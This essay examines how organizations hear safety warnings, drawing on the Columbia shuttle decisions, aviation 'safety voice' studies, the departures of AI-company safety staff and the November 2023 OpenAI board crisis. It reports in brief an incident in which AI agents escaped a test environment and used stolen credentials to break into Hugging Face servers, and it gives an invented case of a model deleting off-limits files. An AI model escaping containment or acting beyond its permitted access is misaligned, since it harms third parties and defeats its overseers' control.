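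Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioning the safety posters on NASA's walls. He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. He told the Board that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. The next day, another office offered to try to get the pictures through its own channel. He declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data.

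In Sarah Kaplan's account of framing contests, rivals begin by fighting over the data. The rivals at Thiokol did so for more than two hours. During Columbia's flight, managers and engineers hardly got that far, because their dispute kept turning to procedure, such as who had asked or whether a requirement existed. The management team discussed the damage on 24 January, as the third topic of its meeting and without the engineers' charts. The engineers had stressed how uncertain their analysis was. Don McCormack, who summarized it, mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" but reported no sign that heat would burn through the wing. Ham restated this as a matter of replacing tiles. Before that discussion began, another official had told the meeting that the crew knew there were "no concerns".

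Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had entered through a hole in the reinforced carbon panels along the front edge of the wing.

Almost nobody had predicted that the foam would break through the carbon panels. The assessment team worked mainly on the tiles. Only one of the 15 possible impacts it considered was on the panels, and the engineers judged that they would withstand the foam. For the tiles they used a computer model called Crater, which NASA had tested on fragments of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece that hit Columbia was about 1,200 cubic inches. The model predicted a gouge deeper than the tile, but the engineers discounted the result because the model was known to overstate the damage from small fragments. They told managers that their analysis did not show a threat to the flight. It would be hindsight to blame managers for missing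 a danger that the specialists had also missed.

It is fairer to judge the engineers on their request for a photograph, which would have been useful whether or not they had guessed right about the damage. They knew what information they lacked and how to get it. NASA had also inspected a shuttle in orbit before. In 1988 debris struck Atlantis during launch, and Mission Control had the crew examine the damage with a camera on the robotic arm. After landing, engineers found that a tile was missing where there happened to be a thick metal plate underneath, which may have saved the ship. Columbia carried no arm, so the photograph would have had to come from outside the shuttle.

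Ham had one argument that would have justified refusing the images, which was that NASA couldn't do anything about any damage they showed. Under the stopping rule that is a good reason, because an image that can't change what anyone does is no use, however easy it is to get. While the inquiry was still under way, the journalist Tim Furniss reported that it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome. The Board later described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home, although it had months to work them out and NASA would have had days. During the flight, managers assumed that neither was possible. They had little reason to check, since they already thought the damage was minor, and they saw no point in looking for damage because they believed nothing could be done about it.

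## How the wording of a warning and the standing of the person giving it affect the response

In the invented case of the AI company, a tester found that a new model deleted off-limits files in three of 400 trial tasks. She could report a failure rate of under 1 percent, which sounds like a bug. If customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, she could also report 7,500 wrongful deletions a day. Both figures come from the same count, but her managers would probably react to them differently. She also has to decide whom to tell, when, and whether to bring anyone along.

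Management researchers call raising a concern with senior managers "issue selling." *Selling Issues to Top Management* (Dutton and Ashford, 1993) starts from the fact that senior managers have little time and attention. An employee has to compete for that attention before managers decide anything about the problem she raises, so a warning can fail without anyone rejecting it.

### How employees sell a concern

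Much of the early research relied on asking managers what they had done. In *Moves that matter*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (2001) examined 82 accounts of attempts to get an issue onto top management's agenda. MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the study, *Issue Selling in the Organization*, groups the managers' moves into packaging, involvement and process. Packaging means presenting the issue with the logic of a business plan, or connecting it to a goal the company already has. Involvement means recruiting peers and superiors, formally or informally. Process covers the choice of channel, preparation and timing, including when to keep pushing.

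The tester might connect the deletions to a promise in the company's contracts, ask the head of security to sign her report, and send it before anyone announces a release date.

The accounts all came from managers at one organization, who gave them after the event. A manager who got her way may credit her pitch for a decision her boss had already made. Dutton and colleagues presented the results as managers' own theories of what works, which is the right way to read them.

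Many concerns are never raised. In *Reading the wind*, Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997) found, in two studies of how middle managers decide whether to raise an issue, that the favorable signs managers named most often were a supportive culture and a top management willing to listen. Managers who don't see those signs may keep quiet, however well they could have worded their concern.

Skill at issue selling also takes time to build. *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* follows a group at a high-tech manufacturer that spent six years trying to bring environmental concerns into the design of new manufacturing processes. The group gradually accumulated assets and adjusted its moves based on what had worked before. A tester with a launch next week doesn't have time to do the same, so she has to rely on the standing she already has.

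### Moral language and business language

In a later list of tips for middle managers, summarized in University of Michigan News' *Seven steps to selling your idea to the boss*, Ashford and James Detert advise employees to learn their audience's goals and values and tailor the pitch to them. Employees often assume managers' goals are financial, and earlier research found that they thought economic language was the best way to sell a social issue.

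Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, tested that belief with field surveys and an experiment, on issues including protecting the environment, expanding health care and curbing poverty. The researchers counted an employee's attempt as a success if it got a manager to spend time on the issue, according to the Center for Positive Organizations' *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*. Moral language worked better than economic language, especially when employees tied it to the company's values and mission. It seems to have worked by making managers expect to feel guilty if they did nothing.

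Mayer's slides for Ethical Systems (2016) report results from five studies at an earlier stage of the work. The researchers asked employees which arguments they had used and asked managers how effective the appeal had been, which is better than having employees rate themselves. The business case had no effect, and the moral case helped only sometimes, working best when it fit the company's mission. The axis on Mayer's chart of the findings runs only from 5 to 6, so the differences it shows are at most one point in rated effectiveness.

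Rank mattered less than might be expected. In the press release *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), Mayer pointed out that the people trying to make change were lower-level employees and that many of them succeeded.

This may not carry over to safety warnings. Canceling a launch is a much bigger step than giving an issue some time. Someone who makes a moral argument for cleaner energy also accuses nobody in particular, whereas someone who makes one against releasing a product implies that the people who approved it, who may be in the room, were about to do something wrong. The Columbia engineer Rodney Rocha made this kind of appeal in an email that mentioned NASA's own safety posters, but he never sent it, so nobody knows how his managers would have responded.

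### Speaking up and being heard

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) used transcripts of what crews said to test the common assumption that accidents happen because somebody saw the danger and kept quiet. The transcripts came from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of speech by captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked every turn in which someone raised a hazard (safety voice). They then scored the reply in the next three turns (safety listening) as −1 for disagreement, 0 for no response, 1 for verbal agreement and 2 for immediate action.

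Somebody spoke up in all but two of the accidents. One of the exceptions was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed. The average reply scored 0.89, close to verbal agreement. In 82 accidents every reply was favorable, but in 33 the crew repeatedly ignored or dismissed warnings. On one flight an engineer twice told the others their airspeed was low while they were busy looking for a strobe light, and the plane stalled.

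The data include only flights that ended in accidents, so they cannot show whether speaking up prevents accidents. Suppose that 1,000 flights get into serious trouble. Somebody speaks up on 990 of them, and 10 percent of those crash, which makes 99. Nobody speaks up on the other ten, and half of those crash, which makes five. In this invented example, a warning cuts the risk of a crash from 50 percent to 10 percent, yet somebody had given a warning before about 95 percent of the crashes. Noort and colleagues acknowledge that they would need records of near misses to measure how much harm warnings prevent. But their results do undermine the assumption that silence is the usual cause of accidents.

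The evidence on rank is weaker than it looks. Noort and colleagues report that crews listened less to junior members than to captains, but the statistics printed for this finding cannot all be right. They give an F value of 1.345 and a p-value of 0.002, but with their sample, that F value should give a p-value of about 0.25. This means a difference at least that large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if rank made no difference. The same mismatch affects their finding that listening improved after airlines began training crews in teamwork in the early 1980s.

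They also tested whether rank kept people quiet, using a published index of how far people in the airline's home country accept inequality of power. Junior crew were about 1.5 times less likely to speak up when the index was 50 points higher, but crews at airlines from higher-scoring countries did not listen any worse. Flights with poor listening also had fewer warnings, which suggests that people who get ignored stop trying, but listening explained only about 4 percent of the variation in warnings.

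The wording of a warning can also affect how people respond. Before TWA Flight 514 crashed after descending to an unsafe altitude, the first officer remarked that he hated "the altitude jumping around" and that watching it gave you a headache. The captain was looking for the ground and did not respond. The coders counted the remark as a warning, but a busy captain could easily have taken it for grumbling. In *The sounds of safety silence* (2021), Noort, Reader and Gillespie use the term "muted safety voice" for concerns that people only partly express.

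More recent work has focused on the listener. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety listening in organizations*, reviewed research from several fields and found 36 terms and definitions for safety listening, most of them about what motivates listeners. In a second paper, *Safety listening in high-risk situations* (2025), they looked at what listeners did. They propose that good listeners act on a concern or help to work out what it means, while bad ones dismiss it or make only a token response.

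The cockpit scores can count token engagement as agreement. On one flight a first officer worried that the plane wouldn't get much of a run-up before takeoff. The captain replied, "No. Just do the best we can," and the coders recorded this as agreement. An average close to verbal agreement may therefore make crews look more responsive than they were, because a captain could agree with a warning and carry on as before. Managers can do the same, and it is harder to complain about than a refusal. *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool* (Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) has since described a method for coding replies in real conversations, which should make it easier to measure the difference between token and real agreement.

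### When the dispute turns to the person

An argument over a warning can last months in a company, and the person who raised the concern could lose their job, whereas a cockpit crew has minutes to settle an argument and everyone aboard shares the danger. In Sarah Kaplan's model, managers who cannot settle a dispute over data start to argue about who is entitled to speak. Staff whose job is to object therefore constantly risk having their right to speak questioned.

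For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila interviewed technology workers responsible for building ethics into products. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches, and they couldn't easily express their concerns in the metrics companies use to reward people. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships they depended on, which would rule out the kind of gradual build-up that the environmental group managed over six years. The researchers concluded that workers who raised ethical issues took on great personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalized backgrounds.

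Three well-known departures show how the argument over standing works in practice.

Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics research team at Google. In late 2020 she and her co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google wanted its employees to withdraw the paper or take their names off it. Gebru set conditions for doing so, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused. She also sent a message to an internal mailing list criticizing the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation immediately, and cited the message as conduct it did not expect from a manager.

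Gebru said that Google had fired her. Jeff Dean, who led the company's AI research, told staff that she had resigned and that the paper ignored relevant research. Both were describing the same emails, in which she offered to leave at a later date under certain conditions and Google chose the date. The wording matters because "resigned" implies that leaving was her decision, while people who hear "fired" may ask what she was being punished for.

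Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Fortune's sources also said that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched that month. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that there was much more to do and said the company was committed to doing it. His reply left Leike's standing intact, though a promise to do more can be token engagement.

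Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, in charge of the rules for how people could use its products. She opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexually explicit conversations. She also thought that OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak and that the company could not reliably keep adult content away from teenagers. OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company's stated reason was that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". It also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

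This account comes from anonymous sources and statements in the Wall Street Journal, which other outlets retold in different ways. Landymore, writing in Futurism, called the whole thing "shady" under the headline *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. Gizmodo's headline was *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. Someone who read only the headlines would get two different stories, although neither outlet had evidence that the other lacked.

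The timing of a dismissal is weak evidence about its motive. Objecting to products is part of a vice president of product policy's job, so almost any date on which OpenAI dismissed her would have followed an objection. But a company that wanted to get rid of a critic would look for a reason unrelated to the criticism. To tell whether the stated reason was the real one, an outsider would need to know how the company treated people who faced similar allegations but hadn't objected to anything, and companies seldom publish that.

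The allegation has no bearing on whether adult mode was safe. If one in ten teenagers could get past an age check, that would be true whether or not Beiermeister had discriminated against anybody.

### What happened to the person and what happened to the measure

| Person | What they wanted | What happened to them | What happened to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Publication of a paper urging caution about large language models | Left Google at once and later founded a research institute | The paper came out in March 2021, but Google went on to build larger models |
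| Leike | More priority for safety research | Joined Anthropic, a rival company | OpenAI broke up his team |
| Beiermeister | No adult mode, and better protection for children | Lost her job in January 2026 | OpenAI shelved adult mode in March 2026 |

Beiermeister's case is the surprising one, because OpenAI dropped the product, adult mode, less than three months after dismissing her. Altman had announced it in October 2025. When people objected, he answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The company planned to launch adult mode in December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and then put it off indefinitely.

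The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting, gives the fullest explanation of the decision. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Outside advisers feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of checking identity documents, and in internal tests the estimate was wrong about 10 percent of the time. If that rate held for minors, about one in ten who tried would get in.

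Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". They also knew that Grok, a chatbot from the competitor xAI, had generated illegal sexual images of children, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). TechSpot reported OpenAI's own explanation, which was that it was refocusing on other products.

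Beiermeister was concerned about teenagers, and the age tests bore out her concern. But her objection may not have changed the decision. None of these reports credits her, and the investors' doubts or the engineers' difficulties might have been enough without her. She may also have helped persuade colleagues who kept objecting after she left. An organization can reject the person who gives a warning and later accept the same argument when somebody else makes it or when ignoring it would cost money.

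Both sides could use moral language that fit the company's values. Altman based his case on the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", while staff who opposed adult mode appealed to the company's mission to build AI that benefits humanity. Mayer and colleagues' advice to appeal to the company's values is less useful when those values support both sides.

Beiermeister's side has not won for good either. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still described adult mode as a project without a launch date, so it could still be released.

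### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three more safety staff in the autumn of 2026, and this time both sides argued in public. The three were Jasmine Wang, who managed safety programs, and the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's investigation of a serious incident that July. OpenAI's AI agents had got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

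OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken the trust their work required. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give specific reasons. In a later statement, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

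Korbak, Wang and Balesni give their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking a story to the press about AI designs that would be harder to monitor, but they do not deny some other conduct that might worry an employer. Wang had access to an executive's email. She says the company gave her this access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and says she reported it within minutes. Balesni shared materials with people outside the company after removing sensitive details and checking with his managers. Korbak was in close contact with METR while, the three point out, OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation.

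So the disagreement may be less about what they did than about whether the rules allowed it at the time. Staff who work with outside auditors have to share information as part of their job, and where the rules are vague, whether a colleague sees this as diligence or a leak will depend on whether the colleague trusts them. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence of clear violations. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the company enforced an existing rule or decided afterward that the conduct was prohibited.

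The letter's first demand was that OpenAI keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators the kind of ongoing access employees have. The three feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. In mid-November, in a post called "Our first phase of embedded assessments", OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR, that would work inside the company. The groups can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

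The company met that demand after dismissing the three, but it had made the promise before the dispute began and might have kept it anyway. The three also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, because they believed their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. That fear would be hard to detect from outside. Similarly, Noort and colleagues could use the cockpit recordings to count the warnings people gave, but not the ones they kept to themselves.

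## A dismissal without an explanation staff accepted: OpenAI in November 2023

In the dismissals described above, OpenAI's managers removed people who had raised concerns, but in November 2023 the company's directors removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the authority to do so, and they had 52 pages of written allegations against him. Altman had his job back within five days, after almost the entire staff, including the person who had written the allegations, signed a letter telling the directors to resign.

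OpenAI was run by a nonprofit that controlled the business that made ChatGPT. The nonprofit directors' duty was to its mission, not to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most kinds of work), benefits all of humanity. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They were one vote short of a majority, so they could not remove Altman unless Sutskever joined them.

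### The memo

In a deposition on 1 October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever explained how he came to join the outside directors. He had been telling them about his worries when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then wrote a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

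He testified that he had been considering this for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The wait fits the view that the dismissal was a coup, but it doesn't rule out good faith, because a director who honestly believed that the chief executive was deceiving the board would also have needed a majority to remove him.

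The memo's main weakness was its heavy reliance on one person. Sutskever said that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He also repeated things she had told him without checking them. For example, he wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behavior. Murati had attributed this to Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Nor did he speak to Jason Kwon or Diane Yoon, colleagues the memo named in connection with particular incidents. When a lawyer asked why not, he answered, "It didn't occur to me."

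Murati has since repeated one of the main allegations under oath. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. The Verge (2026) reported that she had checked with Kwon at the time, found that his account did not match Altman's, and sent the model through the safety board as a precaution. The directors could therefore have gained a second witness by speaking briefly with Kwon.

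### Friday and Saturday

On Thursday, 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. Their announcement on Friday, which Fortune (2023) quoted, gave one reason, that Altman had hindered the board's work because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would stay on as president. He resigned a few hours later.

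The directors gave a general reason for dismissing Altman but no details. An employee who read their statement couldn't tell whether he had concealed a fraud, a frightening test result or a squabble with a director, and each would call for a different response. People on social media offered their own theories.

At a staff meeting that afternoon, someone asked Sutskever whether the dismissal was a coup. According to The Information, a technology news site, he said he could see why people would choose that word, but that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. He conceded that the directors had not handled it ideally.

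Sutskever appealed to a value his audience already held, which Benford and Snow call amplifying. But the employees also believed they had been pursuing the mission under Altman. To see how the dismissal served the mission, they needed to know something Altman had done, and Sutskever didn't tell them.

On Saturday, Lightcap sent the staff a memo saying that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to anything about the company's finances, business, safety or security. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Lightcap was not a director, but his explanation was more specific than the board's, and it ruled out most of the reasons that employees might have accepted. The usual remedy for a breakdown in communication is to get people talking again, perhaps with a mediator, so anyone who believed Lightcap would think the dismissal far too harsh.

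A harsher account was also circulating. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." The Mendocino Voice (2026) covered the day the jury saw her testimony. Her account of the calls is secondhand. Altman's sworn description of his reaction is milder but similar in spirit. California Insider quoted him as saying he had felt "an incredible betrayal" while watching years of his work come close to destruction.

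The coup story was easier to support than the directors' account because it needed no documents. Everyone already knew that four directors had removed the other two without warning. The story also came with an obvious remedy, which was to reinstate Altman.

Sutskever's testimony suggests that the directors had agreed to remove Altman without agreeing on who would lead OpenAI afterward, though this is only one participant's recollection. He testified that during the weekend after the dismissal, the directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, about a proposal to merge the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed it and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

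### Murati and the missing justification

Murati was the directors' best hope of winning over the managers. She had supplied much of the evidence and was now in charge. Field reports that, by Toner's account, Murati told the directors she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati had this backwards, because her own support would have done more than anything else to make the decision legitimate. Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner testified, without realizing "that she was the wind". Toner also said Murati seemed uninterested in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had helped bring about the dismissal.

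Murati gave a different account, testifying that Altman had said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, but that she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). She thought the directors had not been transparent or followed a process that anyone could trust (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, 2026).

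Murati's position is less contradictory than Toner made it sound. Someone who tells a director that her boss is undermining her may want the director to talk to him, not fire him. In September 2022, Murati wrote a list of criticisms that apparently went straight to Altman, and in it she asked him to raise problems with her directly. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

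But the fuller justification she wanted would have included her own screenshots. The directors could not present their strongest evidence without exposing her as its source, and she did not volunteer to be identified. If she had told the staff on Friday what she later told the court, they would have heard the complaint from the executive best placed to know, and they could have debated it as well as the directors' conduct.

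By Sunday evening she was exchanging texts with Altman, 78 in 14 hours. When Altman asked whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She also said the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he could not be chief executive. The directors had therefore explained their reasons in conversation to at least one senior manager, but had failed to persuade her.

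In another statement that day, the directors said they stood by their decision and that Altman's behavior and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". This was a slightly longer version of Friday's announcement and still gave no example. Murati texted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name on it, apparently referring to this statement. The directors then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

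### The staff letter

On Monday, 20 November, employees sent the directors a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reported an early count of more than 500 signatures. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported that at least 725 of about 770 employees had signed by the next day.

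As at CommCorp, the argument moved from the evidence to people's standing, this time within a few paragraphs. In the letter printed in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, the employees complained that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite many requests for specific facts. They then accused the directors of negotiating in bad faith and being incapable of carrying out their duties. The accusations supported each other, because a director who makes a serious allegation and won't back it up looks unfit for the job.

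Murati's was the first signature on the letter, and Sutskever signed too. The letter complained that the directors had provided no written evidence, but Sutskever had written a 52-page memo, and Murati had supplied most of its exhibits. He testified that he had probably shown her the finished memo, though he could not be certain. The complaint may still have been accurate, since nothing in the testimony suggests that the directors gave the memo to the leadership team. Hundreds of people who had never heard of the memo signed in good faith. Murati and Sutskever knew that written evidence existed, but the letter gave the other signatories no indication of it.

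It is hard to say whether publishing the memo would have saved the directors. Their opponents would soon have noticed how much of it depended on Murati, and she might have disowned the directors' conclusions. But staff would have read screenshots of Altman's own messages, which would have made it difficult to keep calling the matter a breakdown in communication.

Sutskever wrote on X that day, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," as South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported. He later said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would not survive otherwise. The remaining directors held out a little longer. A source told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), that the directors were prepared to find out whether the employees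 would really quit. They gave way on Tuesday. Altman and Brockman returned to the company, and only D'Angelo of the four kept a seat on the board.

### Would OpenAI's destruction have been "consistent with the mission"?

In the letter's most damaging sentence, the employees wrote that the board had told OpenAI's executives that the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission," a remark one director had made.

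The letter attributed the remark to the directors as a group. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, attributed it to Toner, and Sutskever said he remembered it. In that version, the executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent, or words to that effect. Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that". Nobody has produced a recording, so the exact words are uncertain. Both versions come from people who had turned against the directors or were acting for the company.

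The remark is easy to defend as a general statement. The mission concerned humanity, and OpenAI was only a means to it. If the company were about to build something disastrous, closing it would serve the mission. Toner made a related argument to the Wall Street Journal two weeks later. As Fortune (2023) relayed it, a lawyer for OpenAI had told her she would breach her legal duties if she did not resign and the company collapsed. She answered that the duty to humanity came first.

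But the executives were asking about OpenAI that weekend. To show that its destruction would serve the mission, Toner would have had to show that the world would be better off without the company. Most of the staff would probably have moved to Microsoft and continued their work under Altman, with no nonprofit board above them. By letting the company collapse, the directors would have lost whatever control they had and perhaps slowed the research by a few months.

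Sutskever drew the same distinction in his deposition. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which the answer would be yes, but at that point it was "definitely" no. He had wanted Altman gone as much as anyone, so he disagreed with Toner here about what the removal was worth.

The employees took the remark as an explanation for the directors' silence. Until then, a charitable reader could suppose that the directors had good reasons but explained them badly. Now they appeared willing to wreck the company over a complaint they would not describe. The remark also weakened the threat to leave, which had brought everyone into talks, because such a threat works only on people who mind losing the company. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". In their letter, the employees responded by questioning whether such people should be directors at all.

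### Was it a safety intervention?

Nearly everyone who spoke for the company denied that the dismissal was about safety, and so did some people on the other side. Lightcap denied it on the Saturday. Shear wrote on X that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. When Toner left the board at the end of November, she wrote that the directors had not fired Altman to slow down OpenAI's work, and a week later she told the Wall Street Journal that the issue was trust.

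The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, reached a similar conclusion. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers.

McCauley's deposition is hard to reconcile with such a clean separation. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a lawyer named six incidents and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision.

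| What McCauley agreed had contributed | Connection with safety |
|---|---|
| Altman dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | Who would oversee safety |
| He said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Safety review |
| He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without the safety board's review | Safety review |
| He did not tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT | Oversight of a release |
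| He misrepresented McCauley as having said that Toner should leave the board | None |
| He said the legal department had told him that GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review | Safety review |

Four of the six items on the list involve safety reviews or safety expertise, but the lawyer chose the list and McCauley mostly just said yes. Other grievances had little to do with safety and could concern an honest director at any company. Toner testified that Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he was supposed to have no financial interest in the company. Altman had also proposed a large campaign donation to Will Hurd, a politician who was in talks to join the board.

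The GPT-4 Turbo incident shows how both accounts can be right. At the trial, Musk's lawyer argued that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Murati said she made sure the safety board reviewed it, in which case no unreviewed model reached the public. The directors complained that Altman had misrepresented whether it needed a review. WilmerHale called that a matter of trust, but it can also be called a matter of safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, took the second view. He said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

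Suppose a hospital dismisses the head of its laboratory for saying the machines had passed inspections that never took place. Nobody has found a patient with a wrong test result. The hospital could truthfully announce that the dismissal was about honesty, not harm to any patient. Most people would still say it had something to do with patient safety, because the inspections exist to protect patients.

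OpenAI's directors depended even more on what managers told them, because they had no simple measure of safety to check. Toner testified that building AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe, and she said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to hearing little. McCauley said she had doubted that the nonprofit had meaningful oversight of the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

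The two women therefore seem to have meant the dismissal as an indirect safety intervention. They wanted a chief executive who would tell them the truth if a product was dangerous, and were not trying to stop a particular product. Sutskever's motives are harder to classify. Most of what has become public from his memo concerns lying and mismanagement among executives, but he defended the decision to staff by appealing to the mission. Murati, whose evidence started much of this, says that safety was not her concern. A better test would be to ask the directors whether they would have dismissed a chief executive who misled them just as often about something unrelated to safety, such as office leases, but nobody seems to have asked.

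The denials were honest but narrow, and they did not help the directors. Saying that they could not trust Altman was a weaker reason for firing him than saying that they could not trust him about whether models had passed their safety reviews. OpenAI's employees had joined a company that talked constantly about the dangers of AI, and many of them might have taken the more specific reason seriously. Murati and Kwon could also have confirmed or denied it.

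### Why the directors kept it secret

The directors had a serious argument for telling almost nobody beforehand. Sutskever testified that he did not send Altman the memo because, if Altman had known of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the outside directors by disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that she had expected Altman to do everything in his power to stop the directors as soon as he suspected anything.

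In April 2023, Altman emailed the board suggesting that D'Angelo step down because of a conflict of interest. Toner testified that D'Angelo's company did not meet the directors' agreed definition of a conflict, and that Altman and Brockman seemed to be looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun to ask more questions. In October, Toner published a paper that compared Anthropic favorably with OpenAI, and Altman discussed removing her with Sutskever, who at one point supported the idea. A few weeks later, Toner and Sutskever were both in the four-to-two majority that voted to dismiss Altman. If one of the four had changed their mind, or Altman had replaced one of them with a friend, the board would have split three to three.

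Each witness the directors interviewed would have added to the risk of Altman being tipped off. If each had a 10 percent chance of tipping him off, a number invented for illustration, the risk would be 19 percent with two interviews and 47 percent with six (1 − 0.9⁶). If discovery meant certain failure, six interviews would have been too risky, but two might have been worthwhile, particularly if one was with Kwon.

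WilmerHale found that the directors acted on "an abridged timeframe", without notifying important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Sutskever himself called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience. He came to think that secondhand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

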